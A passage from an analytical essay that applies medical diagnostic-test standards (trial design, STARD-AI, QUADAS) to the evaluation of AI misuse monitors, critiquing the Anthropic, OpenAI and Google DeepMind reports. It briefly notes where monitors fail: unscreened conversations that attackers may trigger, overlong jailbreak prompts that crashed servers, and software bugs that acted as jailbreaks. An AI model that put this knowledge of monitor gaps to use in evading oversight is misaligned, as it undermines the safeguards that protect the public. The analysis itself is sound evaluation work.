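Such a trial would have to be larger than Hong and colleagues' to detect a moderate effect. If 30% of people succeed with the unmonitored model and 15% with the monitored one, each group needs about 120 people for an 80% chance of a significant result. Splitting 153 people three ways gives groups of 51, which could reliably detect only a fall from 30% to about 9% or lower. A small pilot with a current model should come first, because if the model gives novices no real advantage, as Hong and colleagues' result suggests was possible in mid-2025, even a perfect monitor will show no effect.

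The harmless version would still differ from real misuse. Paid volunteers may give up sooner than a committed attacker or try harder than a casual one. The guarded model also isn't trained to refuse requests about a harmless bacterium, so the trial would measure the monitor alone rather than the monitor combined with the model's refusals.

Comparing two monitors on real traffic takes fewer resources. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* discusses medical trials that randomise only the patients on whom two tests disagree, since the others would get the same treatment either way. A company could run both monitors on every exchange and, where they disagree, choose at random which verdict to follow. If they disagree on one exchange in 1,000, a million exchanges contain 1,000 informative ones. The company would knowingly let through some answers that one monitor had flagged,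 so the method suits milder misuse, such as spam, rather than weapons.

When randomising individuals isn't practical, a company can introduce a monitor in some places before others, much as the Quebec and German researchers compared regions. It would have to stop users in the monitored places from opening accounts in the unmonitored ones, or the comparison would understate the monitor's effect.

### When the harm is too rare for a trial

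The obvious objection is that the harms people fear most, such as an engineered epidemic, are far too rare for any trial. For that outcome the objection is right. A trial with two equal groups and an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the risk needs about

$$\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln 0.5)^2} \approx 65$$

catastrophes. Medicine has the same problem on a smaller scale, as all those underpowered trials on deaths suggest. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues note that trials of tests often need samples several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments, and they recommend decision models where trials aren't practicable. A model of this kind combines separate estimates for each step from test to outcome.

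A monitor's developer could do the same, using red-teaming to estimate sensitivity under attack, its own records to find the share of flags acted on, and a trial with harmless tasks to measure the effect of a block. The weakest part would be the last step, from a completed task to harm, because no trial with a harmless task can measure it. Such a trial can therefore show that a monitor is bad more readily than it can show that one is good. If paid novices routinely get past the monitor and grow the forbidden bacterium, there is little reason to expect it to stop a determined attacker.

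High stakes are a reasonable argument for running a monitor before there is evidence that acting on its flags reduces harm, but they don't make that evidence unnecessary. Suppose one catastrophe is as bad as a billion wrongful blocks. A monitor that wrongly blocks 500 of every million exchanges then prevents as much harm as it causes if it prevents one catastrophe in two trillion exchanges, which is about five and a half years of traffic for a service with a billion exchanges a day. The same reasoning would justify almost any false positive rate if the catastrophe were assumed to be bad enough. It also doesn't show that the monitor would prevent the catastrophe, and a company that relies on it still has to choose between monitors.

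The objection is much weaker for monitors that target common harms. Phishing and fraud happen often enough that a company could introduce a monitor in stages and count victims' reports at each stage.

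## Whether published reports on monitors meet medical reporting standards

Most people who want to know how well a monitor works can rely only on its developer's report. Medicine has a checklist for reports on diagnostic tests called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), whose 2015 version has 30 items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added or changed 18 items for tests that use AI, following consultation with more than 240 people.

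Many items in the *STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* fit monitors with little rewording. They cover who labelled the data, whether the researchers fixed the threshold in advance, and whether the test data resemble the population the test is meant for. They also include a table of test results against the reference standard, with confidence intervals.

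A fully reported study can still be a bad one, so reviewers judge the risk of bias with a separate tool, QUADAS-2. Its questions, set out in *Risks of bias and Applicability Judgements in Quadas-2*, a table from a review of allergy skin tests, fall into four domains:

- Selection of cases: did the researchers take a consecutive or random sample and avoid a case-control design?
- Conduct of the test: did they set the threshold in advance and interpret the test without knowing the right answer?
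- Reference standard: is it likely to be correct, and did the people applying it not know the test result?
- Flow and timing: did every patient get the same reference standard, and did the analysis include them all?

The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3 in place of QUADAS-2. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the "flow and timing" domain with one called "analysis", and has reviewers judge each accuracy figure separately instead of the whole study. This makes sense for monitors, because one report may contain both reliable and unreliable figures.

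### Three reports against the four domains

The table applies the QUADAS-2 domains to the reports on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Google DeepMind's probes. None of the three was written to follow medical reporting standards. Two are engineering papers, and the other is a document that accompanied a product.

| Domain | Report | Stated | Missing | What a reader can't work out |
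|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Cunningham and colleagues | Live traffic, plus about 7,000 red-team exchanges | How many of the 7,000 responses were harmful | The system's sensitivity |
| Selection | OpenAI | Traffic-like conversations for the topical classifier, hard ones for the reasoning monitor | The size of each set and its share of true cases | Specificity, or precision in use |
| Selection | Kramár and colleagues | Nine groups of prompts, with ordinary traffic assumed harmless | Any check of ordinary traffic for real attacks | Whether the rarest false alarms are really false |
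| Conduct | Cunningham and colleagues | For comparisons, thresholds that refuse 0.1% of WildChat | How Anthropic set the final system's thresholds | How it weighed misses against false alarms |
| Conduct | OpenAI | A topical threshold with a recall of at least 0.95 | Whether OpenAI measured recall on separate data | Whether the recall would hold on new conversations |
| Conduct | Kramár and colleagues | A formula that sets the threshold on validation data | Nothing important | – |
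| Reference standard | Cunningham and colleagues | Language models grade answers against rubrics | The grader's error rates | How many "failed" attacks really succeeded |
| Reference standard | OpenAI | Synthetic labels for topic, biologists' labels for harm | The number of biologists and how often they disagreed | Whether the errors are the monitor's or the labels' |
| Reference standard | Kramár and colleagues | Security experts label the short prompts | How often the experts disagreed | Whether the errors are the monitor's or the labels' |
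| Flow | Cunningham and colleagues | The flag rate on live traffic | Labels for any of that traffic, flagged or not | How many harmful exchanges got through |
| Flow | OpenAI | "System reliability" above 99.9% | A definition of reliability, and a check of unflagged traffic | How many conversations went unscreened |
| Flow | Kramár and colleagues | Test-set sizes for seven of the nine groups | Sizes that fit the published error rates | How precise the error rates are |

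The Google DeepMind paper is the most complete of the three, and its account of the thresholds is a good example of the reporting STARD recommends. The researchers first gave a missed attack a weight of 1, found that their monitors missed far too many, and raised the weight to 5. For the selected probe design, the higher weight cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.71% to 8.58% and raised false alarms on ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%. Changing the rule after seeing results is normally a warning sign, but Kramár and colleagues disclose the change and publish both sets of results.

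OpenAI's rule for the topical classifier is harder to assess. The company tested the classifier on a set of conversations, chose a threshold that caught at least 95% of the ones about biology, and reported a recall of 0.960. If it used the same conversations to choose the threshold and measure recall, as its description suggests, the choice of threshold guaranteed a recall of at least 0.95.

Cunningham and colleagues did something similar when they combined pairs of monitors. For each pair, they chose the mix that let the fewest attacks through on the test data. Choosing the mix this way probably made little difference for the probe paired with the small classifier, since an equal mix did almost as well.

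The 0.05% flag rate in the main text comes from a month of shadow deployment, but the production refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, according to a figure caption. Real refusals change how users behave, so the two kinds of measurement may differ.

### Missing counts and error bars

None of the three reports gives a confidence interval for a monitor's sensitivity or specificity. Kramár and colleagues put error bars on a chart of overall error, but the bars mean different things for different monitors. For probes they show how much the result might change with another 100 training runs, and for Gemini they show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. Whether two bars overlap is therefore a weak guide to which monitor is better.

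Readers can sometimes calculate an interval if they know how many prompts each monitor was tested on. The Google DeepMind paper lists 1,718 long attacks in its test set. But according to an appendix, 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks collected overlapped with the training data, which left 436 for a test without overlap. The published miss rates don't match either total. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 6.06%, for example, is 14 out of 231, and nearly all the other miss rates for long attacks also correspond to whole numbers out of 231.

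The paper lists 1,718 long attacks, but its miss rates fit 231, which affects what a reader can conclude. The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks, half as many as Flash. With 1,718 attacks, a difference that large would almost never arise by chance. With 231, it means 7 misses against 14, and a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.12. (A paired test would be better, but it requires knowing which attacks each monitor missed.) Short attacks show the same mismatch, with 918 prompts listed and miss rates that fit 431. There may be a good explanation, such as a later round of filtering, but readers would not have to guess if the paper had included a table of raw counts.

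The figure reported for Anthropic's probe has a related problem. The probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 stored red-team attacks, but its sensitivity is 98.6% only if nearly all of those exchanges contained a harmful answer. If the rate refers to all 7,000, the probe missed about 98 harmful answers. With 98 misses, its sensitivity would be about 90% if the guarded model gave only 1,000 harmful answers in total because most of the attacks failed.

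Examples assumed to be harmless can also be mislabeled. Kramár and colleagues treat ordinary coding traffic as free of attacks, and one of their probes flagged about 0.1% of it, or roughly 33 of 33,132 prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 was an attack, all of these "false alarms" could be correct. Reading the flagged prompts would show how many were attacks.

Reports should also include the number of missing results. OpenAI doesn't define its "system reliability", but it may be the share of conversations on which the monitor returned a result. If so, up to one conversation in 1,000 went unscreened. That would matter little if the failures were random, but attackers may be able to cause them. When Google DeepMind used an automated search to find better jailbreaks, some early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring counted a missing response as a success. Cunningham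 and colleagues also found during testing that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks.

### What regulators and the UK institute ask for

In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), three statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, describe good practice for testing these devices. They say the maker should write the study protocol and analysis plan in advance, freeze the algorithm, and test it on independent data that its developers haven't seen. They also warn that when a device rejects images for poor quality, some of those images may just be difficult cases. They suggest recalculating the accuracy as if the device had got every rejected case wrong. A monitor's developer could do the same with exchanges that time out or exceed the length limit.

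A maker can also commit to a performance goal that the lower end of the confidence interval must exceed. Under such a rule, a measured recall of 0.960 might not meet OpenAI's 0.95 minimum. With 1,000 biology conversations in the test, the interval would run from about 0.946 to 0.971, so its lower end would be too low. At the same recall, OpenAI would need nearly 2,000 conversations to meet the goal.

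The UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in 2025. A developer following them states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion. The evaluation covers all the safeguards together, including the model's refusals and account bans. Like the medical approach, it starts from a stated requirement and continues after release, but the principles are voluntary, while the FDA can keep a device off the market.

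People in medicine don't always follow their field's own advice, especially after a tool is approved. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Reporting is also sometimes incomplete. In one completed copy of the STARD-AI checklist, for a test based on sound recordings, the researchers left nine entries blank, including the sample size calculation, the study protocol and whether the outputs can be audited.

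Dolin and colleagues propose that makers decide in advance how large a fall in performance matters, then test for it regularly. The main obstacle is getting enough labelled examples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 85%, a company would need about 680 labelled harmful exchanges from before the fall and 680 from after it. A company could feasibly collect that many for phishing, but for weapons requests it would probably have to use red-team attacks instead of real traffic, and these may not be typical.

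### Whether full disclosure would help attackers

Companies can reasonably object that a complete report would help attackers evade the monitor. OpenAI says its published account summarises a longer internal one, which it withholds partly because some details could be useful to attackers. It also says inside information, such as the policy text, made the UK institute's testing easier.

The objection is a good reason to withhold policy texts and working jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to most of the gaps in the table. It's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many biologists labelled the test set, how often they disagreed, or how many conversations it contained. Whether to publish miss rates for each kind of attack is harder to decide, since they show where a monitor is weak. Google DeepMind published them but withheld the prompt it used to generate its red-team attacks.

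Outside assessors can examine what a company won't publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

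These arrangements could fill many of the gaps. An assessor could publish the raw counts, the intervals and the labellers' rate of disagreement without revealing any attacks. But to produce an accuracy study, somebody with access would still have to draw a random sample of unflagged exchanges and grade it. Grading 2,000 exchanges at five minutes each would take one person about a month, and that sample would still be too small for very rare harms. Users' privacy may also limit what outsiders can read.

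The assessors' independence has limits too. Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank, but bank examiners have the authority of a government regulator, while the METR staff are there by agreement. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, which might not include the monitors. If an assessor finds that a monitor misses most attacks of a certain kind, the company has a better excuse to redact that finding than any other, even though it is the one the public most needs.

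### Whether monitors change too fast

A medical device may take years to reach the market, while a company might update its monitor every month. Waiting for approval each time would leave known weaknesses open, so the objection has force against approval in the medical style. (The change control plans described in the section on bench tests are one way for a regulator to avoid the wait.)

Rapid change in AI systems is a weak argument against better reporting. STARD is a reporting checklist, and it doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing a product. A company that has just tested a monitor already has the counts it needs to calculate confidence intervals, which takes minutes. If anything, rapid change is a reason to report more carefully, because readers need to know which version the figures describe. The UK institute's testing of OpenAI's safeguards, for example, began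 on an older model with earlier defences.

New human labels take time, and a company can't commission a fresh panel of biologists every month. It could instead rerun the same secret test set after each update, replacing part of the set a few times a year so that developers don't gradually tune the monitor to it. Assessors inside the company could hold the set and run the tests, but they would need to publish quickly. If OpenAI asks for a two-month delay and updates the monitor monthly, the report will describe a version that is no longer in use.
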